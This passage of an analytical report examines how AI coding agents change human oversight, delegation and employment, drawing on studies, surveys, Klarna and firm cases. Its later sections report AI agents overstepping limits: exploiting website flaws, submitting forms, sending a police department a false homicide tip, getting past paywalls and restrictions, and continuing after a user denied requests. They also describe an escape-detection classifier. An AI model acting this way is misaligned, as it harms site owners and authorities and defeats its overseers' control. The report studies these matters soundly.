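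Each interpretation is probably true of some users. If people only wanted better-designed oversight, most of those who turned off the checks should have moved to automated review once they could. Anthropic began offering it in March, but a quarter of sessions still started with the checks off. That supports the demand explanation, but until August customers had to pay for the extra computation the reviewing model used, so some may have skipped it to save money. The quarter is also a share of sessions, not users, so a smaller group of heavy users could account for it.

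Three quarters of sessions started with at least some checks in place, but the figures don't show whether those users preferred the checks or had never considered the setting. A new default could have a large effect on users who had never considered it, even if demand fully explains what the others did.

### Did fewer prompts lead to more harm?

Anthropic also compared manual approval with automated review, using real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It included only accounts that allowed their data to be used for training. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database. Of those with automated review, 2.4% did.

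These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurred across all sessions. Suppose both modes had the same total number of sessions, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 under manual approval and 3,000 under automated review. The flagged sessions would then include 63 harmful ones under manual approval and 72 under automated review, so harm would be slightly more common with automated review. Anthropic would need to publish the flagging rates to rule this out.

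Automated review was also still optional, and the people and firms that chose it may have been more careful or had safer work. The same problem affects Anthropic's finding that users of automated review on Team and Enterprise plans complete about 25% more pull requests. More productive programmers may have adopted it sooner.

### The August switch as a natural experiment

The change of default offers a way round some of these selection effects. A natural experiment is an event that happens to treat similar groups differently, without researchers assigning them. In August 2026, people on Team plans got automated review by default while those on Enterprise plans did not. Researchers could estimate the effect as:

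effect of the default = change on Team plans − change on Enterprise plans

Suppose the share of sessions with only one human prompt rose from 30% to 42% on Team plans and from 30% to 35% on Enterprise plans. Five points of the Team increase would probably have happened anyway, which leaves seven to attribute to the default. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute all twelve points to the default, even though behaviour was already changing. The share of users with their own rules for allowing commands had been growing by about five points every five weeks.

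The estimate is reliable only if the two groups would otherwise have followed similar trends, and researchers would need several months of earlier records to check this. They would also have to compare everyone on each plan, including people who switched back to manual approval. Leaving those people out would bring back the selection effect, because the remaining users would be the ones who liked the new default.

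New users could provide an even better comparison. Anthropic stopped charging individual and Team customers for the reviewing model on August 7, a week before it changed their default from manual approval to automated review. People who joined between August 7 and 13 therefore had a different default from those who joined the following week, but the same price. Comparing their first sessions would separate the effect of the default from that of the price, as long as the announcement didn't attract a different kind of customer.

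Comparing these new users could also show how many people have a firm preference. Suppose 40% of the earlier group turned on automated review in their first session, and 90% of the later group kept it. The default would have determined the setting for about half of new users. If the two percentages were nearly equal, most people would have chosen the same setting whatever default Anthropic set, and demand would be the better explanation.

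For each session, researchers would need the sign-up date, plan, model, starting mode, type of task, and any settings an administrator imposed. To measure delegation, they would also need the number of prompts, actions and interruptions, and ideally Anthropic's estimates of who made which decisions. Anthropic appears to collect or estimate most of this already. Its late-October rollout of automated review in most of its other apps could provide a second test, with more users who aren't programmers.

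To find out whether human oversight of the finished work changed, researchers would have to link Anthropic's session records to customers' GitHub records, which show who approved each pull request and what they asked to change. If colleagues requested more corrections after the switch, people may have moved some of their checking from the prompts to the pull request. If colleagues approved larger changes in less time and found fewer problems, the agent might have improved, or the reviewers might have stopped reading carefully. Researchers could plant a few known errors in the pull requests and see whether reviewers catch them, which would help distinguish between these explanations.

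## Studies of output and employment: do firms replace workers and reviewers?

Records of prompts and sessions show how much work people hand over to AI, but not whether a firm ends up with more finished software, fewer staff or fewer people checking the result. GitHub's public history shows how much of the extra code became a product and whether anyone reviewed it. Payrolls and official registers show whom firms employ.

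### More code, but few extra releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers who started using one of three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents. Interactive agents, such as Claude Code on a developer's own computer, edit files while the developer watches. Autonomous agents, such as Codex running remotely, work alone and return a pull request. The economists combined public GitHub activity with confidential Microsoft data on who used Copilot.

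People often try a new tool when they are about to be busy, which would make almost any tool look effective. The economists therefore matched each adopter with a developer who had made a pull request on the same date one year earlier. They used the previous year because many developers now use AI without leaving a public trace. As a check, they ran the same comparison on two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect, and Docker, a tool for packaging software, raised activity by about 23%. Still, if GitHub activity rose during 2025 for an unrelated reason, this method would wrongly attribute the increase to the AI tools.

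The table shows the average increase in a developer's weekly output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a packaged version for users. The last column counts only the agents' own work.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
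| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not measured |

The study's headline figures come from adding the columns together. Commits rise by about 40% with autocomplete, 140% when interactive agents are added, and 180% when autonomous agents are added too, while releases rise by only about 30%. But these totals combine effects on different people, since the autocomplete users started in 2022 and the agent users in 2025. The 180% also includes commits made by autonomous agents, while the 30% includes nothing from them because they can't publish releases. Without those agents' commits, the increase is still about 145%, so most of the gain in commits still doesn't carry through to releases.

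In the averages, a hobbyist who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as a full-time programmer who doubles a much larger output. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active, who are probably more like firms' employees. The study covers public projects, so it leaves out software that firms write for their own use.

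Customers don't necessarily use the extra software either. Demirer and colleagues found that developers released 30,000 to 50,000 new iPhone apps a month before agents became common, and about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet in Apple's, Google's and Chrome's stores, total use of each month's new apps over their first three months didn't rise. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from 79% to 86%. This matters for jobs because, in the task model, automation creates work elsewhere partly by helping firms sell more.

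### Why ten times the code adds so little

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to a human bottleneck. At each stage, people have to combine the output of the previous stage with their own effort, for example by reviewing code or deciding how the parts fit together. The economists estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, so extra code does little to make up for a shortage of human effort. If the amount of code is multiplied by A and human effort stays fixed, the next stage's output is multiplied by:

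(w × A^ρ + 1 − w)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity and w is the weight of the incoming code. An elasticity of 0.25 gives ρ = −3. Suppose code and human effort have equal weights and an agent lets a team write ten times as much code:

(0.5 × 10^−3 + 0.5)^(−1/3) = 0.5005^(−1/3) ≈ 1.26

The final product increases by only about 26%. Doubling the code would have added 21%, and unlimited code would add no more than 26%.

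Equal weights are only an illustration. Demirer and colleagues estimate that incoming code has a weight of about 0.75, which raises the limit at a single stage to 59%. But code must pass through five more stages before release, and the gain shrinks at each one. By their estimates, unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%. Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, which suggests, as they conclude, that these agents also help with some of the later work.

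The elasticity is a rough estimate. The economists chose the two values that best fitted five results for autocomplete, and assumed both were the same at every stage. The number of releases is also a crude measure of final output. A team that ships once a month can put twice as many improvements into each release without changing the count, and the study would then overstate how much human work was holding the team back.

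### More reviewers or less human review?

A firm with more code than its people can handle can add human effort or find a way to do without it. This table continues the example with equal weights, with review as the human stage.

| Code written | Review | Finished output |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | Same people as before | 1.26 times |
| 10 times as much | Twice as many people | 2.51 times |
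| 10 times as much | AI does 10 times as much review | 10 times |

Agents make reviewers more valuable in this example. Before the firm used agents, 10% more review would have raised output by about 4.5%. Once code is plentiful, the same increase raises output by 10%, because only review limits output. A firm might therefore hire reviewers or move its programmers into review.

Removing people from review could bring a much larger gain, but only if the AI's work is good enough without them. In the economists' model, AI output that needs human review is worth nothing until a person reviews it, but real firms can release it unreviewed. Their output figures would show the same tenfold rise whether AI had reviewed the code well or nobody had reviewed it, and the difference would only appear later, as faults. How much a firm worries about those faults depends on who pays for them, as in the earlier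 calculation of when a buyer keeps a reviewer.

### What is happening to review

Some employers seem to be giving people more review work. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed workers in Denmark in late 2024 about new tasks that AI chatbots had created. About 35% of the AI-related tasks involved checking the quality of AI output or handling ethics and compliance. But only about 17% of chatbot users had any new tasks where employers promoted chatbots, and about 8% where employers did nothing to promote them. Some of the checking was of other people's AI use, such as teachers looking for AI-written homework.

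Software projects that use agents don't seem to be adding many more reviewers. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) describes a study of such projects. The researchers concluded that more agent activity "did not necessarily lead to more distributed review practices". Projects also merged pull requests handled by one person at nearly the same rate as those handled by several.

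There is more evidence that code is going unreviewed, although most of it comes from public projects or vendors. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) covers 230 agent-written pull requests that established public projects merged in May and early June 2026. Of these, 44.3% had no human reviewer other than the author. People reviewed 87.5% of the changes from Cursor, an AI code editor, and 78.3% of those from GitHub Copilot, but 38.7% of those from Codex and 33.3% of those from Claude Code.

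Product design could explain these differences, but so could the way Amplifying counts reviews. If an agent opens a pull request from its own account, the programmer who requested the work and reads it carefully can count as an independent reviewer, but the same reading doesn't count if the programmer opens the pull request after working with an agent. The sample is also small, averaging fewer than 40 pull requests per product.

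*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, contributors who change code they haven't previously owned normally receive the most feedback. When AI had co-written their changes, they received the least, and projects merged about 80% of those changes without any explicit review. Someone may still have read them without commenting, and AI may have written the easier changes. But it is worrying that scrutiny fell most for the people least familiar with the code.

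*Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) reports data from inside firms, covering 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. The data comes from Faros AI, a company that sells into this market. As teams moved from low to high AI use, the median review took 441.5% longer and merges without any review rose by 31.3%. Osmani thinks that nobody decided to stop reviewing and that reviewers couldn't keep up. That is plausible, but the 31.3% is hard to interpret because these teams also merged more code. If it measures the number of unreviewed merges, not their share, and total merges rose by the same percentage, the unreviewed share didn't change.

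Many teams now use AI for part of code review. Osmani reports that GitHub's Copilot has carried out more than 60 million reviews, and that an agent takes part in over a fifth of reviews on GitHub. AI review doesn't always replace careful human work. At Anthropic, most pull requests received little scrutiny from anyone before an AI reviewer raised the share that received a substantive review from 16% to 54%.

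AI can also change where people intervene. Osmani has agents sort incoming changes by risk, then spends the most time on the riskiest ones and makes every merge decision personally. Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer who works alone, ships around 40 pull requests a day and has largely stopped reading the code. Chen writes detailed plans for the agents and relies on automated checks before merging. Chen's main check therefore comes before the agents start work, when a person can catch a bad idea but not a mistake the agents make later.

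### Young workers in automated occupations

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed US evidence on the second link, from delegation to employment. Records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month up to June 2026, show no widespread job losses. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% after November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

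Workers aged 22 to 25 did worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three:

0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81

Young people's employment in exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Older workers had no comparable gap. The gap arose because firms hired fewer young people, not because more young people left, since departure rates fell in both the most and the least exposed occupations.

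Brynjolfsson and colleagues then tested whether employment growth varied with the type of AI use. They used Anthropic's March 2025 data to measure the shares of Claude use related to each occupation that were automation and augmentation. For each type, the table shows the difference in employment growth associated with a share one standard deviation higher, which is roughly how much occupations typically differ in that share.

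| Age | More automation | More augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8% | +1.6%, not statistically significant |
| 26–30 | −3.6% | +1.0%, not statistically significant |
| 41–49 | −0.8%, not statistically significant | +2.4% |

This pattern fits the claim that firms hire fewer beginners where people hand whole tasks to AI. In Anthropic's later data, the figure for automation among the youngest workers is similar, at −8.4%. But the study measures automation by occupation, not by employer, so a young bookkeeper counts as working in an automated occupation even if the employer has never bought an AI product. Tasks that people readily hand to Claude may also be easy to send abroad or to do with older software.

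Agents probably did not cause most of the gap, because it had already reached 15% by July 2025, only months after the first widely used coding agents appeared. It grew to 19% over the following year. If AI caused most of the gap, the main products responsible must have been chatbots and autocomplete.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown cause and effect, and they set out the main objections. One is that occupations more exposed to AI employ more graduates, whose prospects may have worsened for other reasons, such as disrupted education during the pandemic. Young workers' employment growth differed by 18 percentage points between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, and adjusting for education halves this gap to nine. In another version of the sample, the adjusted gap is six points and no longer statistically significant. But the adjustment might remove part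 of a real effect, because AI is good at much of what formal education teaches.

Another objection is that exposed occupations boomed early in the pandemic and were already losing ground before ChatGPT. The end of that boom could explain why they returned to their earlier position, but the gap kept widening for more than three years afterward.

National data also show a smaller effect. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 13 points in the ADP payroll records. It was only two points in the government's large American Community Survey, and the margin of error included zero. The two sources nearly agree on professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. The payroll results are therefore more convincing for office jobs in those industries than for the whole economy.

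### Danish employers that adopted chatbots

If AI caused the fall in hiring, employers that adopted it should have cut back more than those that didn't. ADP anonymises its firms, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't test this directly. Humlum and Vestergaard could, because they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces and linked the answers to official records of jobs, hours and earnings. The survey covered 11 exposed occupations, including software development, customer support and accounting. They compared changes after ChatGPT's launch at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with changes at those that didn't.

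Young workers' employment fell in exposed occupations in Denmark too, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. Compared with other employers, those that encouraged chatbots also didn't change how many people they hired or let go, even if they provided a company chatbot and training. Workers who used chatbots saw no detectable change in earnings or hours, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. Of these workers, 85% reported spending the time they saved on other tasks.

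This is good evidence that adopting chatbots didn't lead employers to replace workers in the first two years. It doesn't show the same for agents, because the employment records end in December 2024, before agents spread in 2025. Chatbot use also differed less between workplaces than their policies would suggest. About 41% of workers had used chatbots at work even where employers did nothing to promote them, and only 28% used them daily where employers promoted them most.

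A comparison between employers also can't show a change that affects all of them. Firms without chatbots might have stopped hiring beginners because they expected AI to do the work soon, in which case firms with and without chatbots would both have cut back. Humlum and Vestergaard think such effects were minimal, partly because almost none of the workers who didn't use chatbots reported any effect on their earnings. But those workers had jobs, so we can't learn much from their answers about people whom firms never hired.

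### Design or capability?

None of these studies separates the effect of product design from the effect of model capability. Demirer and colleagues compare different designs, but the autocomplete users had a model from 2022 and the agent users had much better models from 2025.

Their results do suggest that model capability matters even when the type of product stays the same. Among developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release, the increase in commits shrank and levelled off during 2025, then rose sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5, in November. Anthropic was also updating Claude Code itself, which may explain part of the rise. The early autocomplete users, whose model didn't change during the study, had no similar rise.

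*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) comes closer to comparing agents with assistants. The researchers tracked open-source projects monthly after their first agent-written pull request and compared them with similar projects. They measured, among other outcomes, how much code each project produced and how many warnings automated quality checks raised. The study can show what happens to a project's output when it adopts an agent, but not what happens to jobs, because open-source projects are not employers.

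Comparing employers that use different products built on the same model might still mislead, because a firm that already plans to cut staff may be more likely to choose an agent than a Copilot-style tool. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that existing comparisons of firms with and without AI have the same selection problem and often measure adoption poorly.

### Payrolls don't record who checks the work

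Employment data provide almost no information about oversight, because oversight can weaken while staffing stays the same and improve when staffing falls. If the online shop dismissed two of its five programmers and had the other three review every change carefully, employment would fall by 40% but oversight might improve. The Danish study links new review tasks to employment records, but it doesn't measure how many mistakes the reviewers catch.

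Hiring fewer beginners could still weaken oversight later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may replace the formal knowledge that beginners bring while making the practical knowledge of experienced staff more useful. But many experienced reviewers learned to recognise bad code as beginners, by writing some and having a colleague correct it. A firm could keep all its current reviewers and still struggle to replace them in ten years. Each firm also has a reason to leave the training to others, because competitors can hire the people it trains.

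## Surveys and company cases: who wants autonomy and where human sign-off changed

Researchers can use surveys to ask people why they delegate to agents, though what people say is an unreliable guide to what they do. Surveys also help show whether the demand for autonomy comes from the workers who use AI or the firms that buy it. Company cases sometimes show who decided that a person no longer had to approve the work, and why. Payroll and usage records don't show why people delegate or who made that decision.

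### What workers want and what start-ups build

Employers are usually the customers for workplace software, so developers who build what customers want are usually building what employers want. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) surveyed workers instead. Between January and May 2025, 1,500 people in 104 US occupations rated how much they would like AI to take over particular tasks in their jobs, after being prompted to think about job security and how much they enjoyed each task. A panel of 52 AI experts then judged how well the AI of the time could do the same 844 tasks.

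On average, workers favoured automation for 46.1% of the tasks, most often because it would free up time for more valuable work. They were less keen to give up tasks they enjoyed or tasks whose loss might threaten their jobs. In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers most often preferred an equal partnership with the AI. For almost half the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary.

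Shao and colleagues also used an AI model to match these tasks to start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator. They found that 41% of the matches were to tasks that workers had little desire to automate, which the researchers call a critical mismatch. But the average number of start-ups per task didn't differ significantly between the tasks workers wanted to hand over and those they didn't. The start-ups therefore seem to have ignored workers' preferences more than they worked against them, as one would expect if they sell to employers.

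These preferences date from early 2025, when many respondents had probably never used an agent and had to imagine one. The survey also can't show what workers would accept in return for higher pay, or whether their employers would ask them. Y Combinator's start-ups may differ from the large developers that set the defaults on the most popular agents.

### Does autonomy depend on the person or the task?

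Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 people who already use agents, mostly software developers, in August and September 2026. Respondents rated the autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, from 1 for close supervision to 5 for independent work. About half gave a 4 or 5 for testing and for documentation, compared with 34% for planning.

The researchers then split each rating into parts:

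rating = overall average + developer's usual level + activity's usual level + remainder

Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in ratings, and differences between activities for only 2.1%. The remaining 70.3% includes measurement error and cases where a developer trusts an agent with an activity such as debugging much more than expected from their other ratings.

The survey can't show whether delegation depends on developers' personal attitudes or on product design. Respondents gave one rating for each activity rather than one for each agent, and 91% used at least two agents. If one product encourages more autonomy than another, the effect shows up as a difference between the developers who use them, as does the effect of an employer's rules.

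Design may help explain why the type of activity matters so little. Wu and colleagues point out that many agents set permissions for a whole session or project. A developer who wants to supervise security work closely but not documentation work may have no convenient way to do so.

The sample isn't representative either. Wu and colleagues recruited people through LinkedIn, referrals and a paid survey site, and discarded 380 of 583 submissions, most because they were completed implausibly fast.

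### Careful with code, less careful with commands

A developer can check an agent's work by reading the code it wrote or by examining its actions before approving them. Wu and colleagues asked about both and found that people who were careful about code weren't reliably more careful about actions.

| Group | Often approved at least one type of action without close review |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 64% |
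| Carefully review most or all AI-written code | 61% |
| Carefully review less of it | 67% |
| Know of a security or privacy problem with agents | 70% |
| Know of none | 43% |

The gap between 61% and 67% is small enough to be chance, but the gap between the last two rows is too large for that. People who knew about the risks nonetheless approved more without looking closely, and this difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, also reported more unexamined approvals than others for six of the seven types of action.

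People who gave agents more autonomy showed no sign of compensating with other safeguards. Quick approval can be sensible for a familiar command, and some people who approve quickly may watch the agent and interrupt it when necessary. But an employer who assumes that a careful programmer also checks the agent's commands will often be wrong.

*Let the Agent Do It?* found similar habits in 18 interviews and a survey of 115 software practitioners. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, and 20.6% said they approve them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. In answer to another question, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, so at least a fifth of the group said this without also saying that they read the requests carefully. Both figures are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's experiment,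 in which testers rejected about one dangerous command in seven.

Pressure at work helps explain why developers' behaviour differs from their intentions. In the interviews, one practitioner with three hours to deliver something described letting the agent generate it, testing it, and shipping it unread. The approval screen was the same as usual, but the deadline had made the checkpoint meaningless. A respondent to Wu and colleagues' survey complained that the agent created more work than it saved, and added, "Unfortunately we are very pressured to use it." Half of the developers in that survey said they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

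Refusing a request doesn't always work either. A developer in the interview study denied several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The developer couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. A "deny" button normally blocks one action, but the person who presses it may want to rule out the whole approach. A product could let users choose between the two, whereas reading prompts more carefully wouldn't solve the problem.

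### What would persuade developers to delegate more?

Wu and colleagues also asked what would make people willing to give agents more autonomy. Two thirds of the 175 usable answers mentioned reliability, such as getting the work right or understanding the project, and 59% mentioned clearer limits on what the agent may do, a better view of what it is doing, or a way to undo its actions. Better models could provide most of the reliability, but the other requests are largely about product design, so both capability and design affect how much these users are willing to delegate.

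The wording of the question affected the answers. Among the 90 people who answered both questions, 32% mentioned limits when asked about autonomy, but only 12% did when asked for the one thing they would fix or add. Developers may want controls and still choose a faster product without them. Only 20% of all respondents said they log or audit what their agents do, whereas 57.9% in the interview team's survey wanted lasting records or audit logs. The two samples differ, but people may not use the controls they request.

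The most common answer, from 65% of respondents, was that an agent should stop before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. Another 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Anthropic's auto mode discourages pauses for ambiguity, so this default seems to go against what many users say they want. Users might change their minds after a few dozen questions, but the researchers didn't test how many interruptions people would tolerate.

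### The people who delegate most are the most optimistic

Anthropic's own survey avoids some of the problems of self-report because it links about 9,700 people's answers to their use of Claude. People who handed over whole tasks in a larger share of their sessions were more optimistic about how AI would affect their work over the next year. This was true of all six aspects Anthropic asked about, including pay, job security and meaning. They were also more likely to think AI had made their skills more valuable, and they reported learning from AI about as often as everyone else.

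This counts against the idea that products are pushing reluctant workers into delegating. But the pattern could instead reflect selection, if people who like AI both delegate more and expect more from it. Anthropic found much the same pattern after adjusting for how long each person had used Claude, but that is a crude measure of enthusiasm, and the company acknowledges that it can't rule out selection. Its finding about learning also relies on people's own assessments, and someone whose skills are eroding may not notice.

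The sample leaves out many of the people most likely to disagree. It covers only Claude users with at least five recent sessions, so it excludes anyone who had stopped using Claude after losing a job. About 30% worked in computing or mathematics and 23% in management, and only 12% were women. Managers and senior programmers may benefit from delegating tasks that someone else used to do.

Respondents expected junior colleagues to fare worse than themselves. While 10% thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, more than a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing theirs above 60%. That forecast looks far too high, because US payroll records show that firms have hired fewer young people but don't show that more have left. Still, it suggests that many optimistic users expect the harm to fall on beginners.

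None of these surveys covers why managers buy agents, although managers decide staffing. The best available evidence about their reasons is what executives have said about their own companies. Executives have an incentive to make AI sound successful to investors and customers, so what a company did afterwards is more informative than what it announced.

### Klarna wanted fewer staff before it had the product

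Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known case of a firm that replaced customer service work with AI and then brought some people back. According to Gizmodo, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, wanted Klarna to be OpenAI's "favorite guinea pig" in 2023, and the company froze hiring that year and set out to replace as many employees as it could with AI. Klarna was also under financial pressure, and heise online's *After AI offensive* connects Siemiatkowski's enthusiasm to an earlier fall of about 85% in the company's valuation.

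Klarna's customer service assistant, which runs on OpenAI's technology, came later. According to Customer Experience Dive, Klarna announced in February 2024 that the assistant had handled two-thirds of customer service chats in its first month, or 2.3 million conversations. Klarna equated this to the work of 700 full-time agents, a measure of workload rather than job losses.

Siemiatkowski also gave the remaining employees a reason to cooperate by promising to pass on some of the gains from AI through faster pay rises, according to Fortune (2024). Employees whose pay depends on the savings have less reason to point out that the assistant's answers are getting worse.

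In May 2025 he conceded that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was lower quality, as quoted by Outsource Accelerator. Klarna began recruiting people to answer customers remotely, on flexible hours. Many headlines described this as the failure of its AI strategy.

The reversal was much smaller than that. The pilot began with two freelance agents, according to Fortune (2025), while the AI still handled about two-thirds of inquiries. Siemiatkowski told reporters that the new advisers weren't a major change and that he expected the workforce to shrink from 3,000 to 2,500 by the end of the year. OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO* summarises an interview in which he said Klarna was giving AI more customer service work. By early 2026, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*, the company said the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time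 agents.

PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that Klarna hoped the flexible workers would eventually replace the few thousand customer service agents employed by its outside contractors. Because those agents don't count as Klarna employees, the company's headcount wouldn't show it if they lost their work, and Klarna could even appear to be adding people.

Klarna promised customers that they would always be able to reach a person. This is valuable, but it is closer to escalation than to a fixed checkpoint, because nobody at Klarna has to check the assistant's answer before the customer acts on it. The option was also not entirely new, since the technology writer Gergely Orosz tested the assistant in 2024 and found that it quickly passed him on to human support.

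At Klarna, management's aims came before the product. Executives wanted to employ fewer people, chose how much the assistant would do alone, and changed that when quality suffered. OpenAI's technology made this possible, but nothing in the case suggests that OpenAI's design choices gave Klarna the idea.

### Firms that stopped approving each action

The clearest examples of design changing a human checkpoint come from Anthropic's announcement that automated review would be the default in Claude Code. Anthropic names four customers that already used it that way. These are a vendor's claims about satisfied customers, and the announcement would be unlikely to include a firm that had tried automated review and given it up.

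| Firm | What Anthropic says it does | Human checks that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Adobe | One team's agents build and verify pricing and promotional pages for over 90 countries | Engineers review finished pull requests |
| Nuro | Agents run research experiments overnight | Staff review pull requests in the morning |
| Gusto | Engineers were bypassing permission checks, so the firm adopted automated review | Not described |
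| Garner Health | The company made automated review the default for all 550 employees | Not described |

Adobe and Nuro appear to have moved human review from individual actions to the finished work. Whether that is enough depends on how well people review the results, and they may have many pull requests to read after a single night. At Adobe, a wrong price could reach customers in dozens of countries, so reviewing each finished page matters more than approving the commands that produced it.

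Gusto's engineers had grown tired of the prompts in the earlier design, and the firm was responding to that. Anthropic reports that the reviewing model has since blocked something in about 10% of Gusto's sessions, and takes this as evidence that the model is useful. Some of those blocks may have been false alarms, and the figure doesn't include harmful actions that the model allowed. Even so, the reviewing model was probably an improvement for engineers who had been running agents without any checks.

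Garner Health is an example of how a developer's controls can increase an employer's influence, since one decision there changed the starting point for all 550 people. The company also stopped relying on staff-written lists of permitted commands, which were also a form of human control because people decided in advance what the agent could do.

The four company cases support the claim that design can remove or move human checkpoints, but they aren't evidence about jobs, because Anthropic doesn't describe what happened to staffing at any of the firms.

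Anthropic uses the same default for its own staff's work in Claude Code, and it describes three actions that the reviewing model stopped there. In the first, Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. In the second, it was about to delete AI training in progress on hundreds of processors. In the third, it tried to assign full administrative control when the request was for read-only access to billing. Each time, Claude then found a safer route or asked the user.

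Anthropic picked these examples and doesn't say how many dangerous actions got through. It also can't show whether the product's design or management's aims came first, because it is both the developer and the employer. Its engineers still have pull requests to review, but that check was also weak before an AI reviewer began to help.

### Anthropic takes its own agents offline

In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US federal, state and local government agencies. The incidents led it to reduce what its own agents could do. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) lists several kinds of action, including exploiting basic software flaws to run commands and submitting forms that Claude should have left alone. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a police department a homicide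 tip saying it had seen someone matching the description.

Many of the agents had been trying to solve problems that required finding information online. *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds that some got into databases without paying the fees and used link-shortening services to get information past restrictions. Anthropic discovered the incidents in a review that began in July, so nobody had stopped them as they happened. In response, it switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could be confident it could monitor and control its agents.

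Anthropic had already tightened its controls after more serious incidents earlier in the year. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier (a model that sorts actions into categories) that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. If it detects one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also paused some training.

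The October decision withdrew autonomy by limiting what agents could access. Requiring a person to approve each website visit would have been slow, because the tests run largely unattended. A developer that finds its oversight inadequate can therefore use restrictions, which work even when nobody is paying attention, instead of adding reviewers.

The case also supports the explanation that capability and reliability shape design, here toward less autonomy. According to Сизов, Anthropic acknowledged that its alignment training, which teaches models to behave as intended, wasn't yet good enough for skills such as search and computer use. But less than two weeks after the report, Anthropic announced that it would extend the automated-review default to most of its other apps. The two decisions may be consistent, since a reviewing model would check the actions of customers' agents. Still, they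 show that a developer can reduce autonomy in its own tests while making it easier for customers to stop approving each action.
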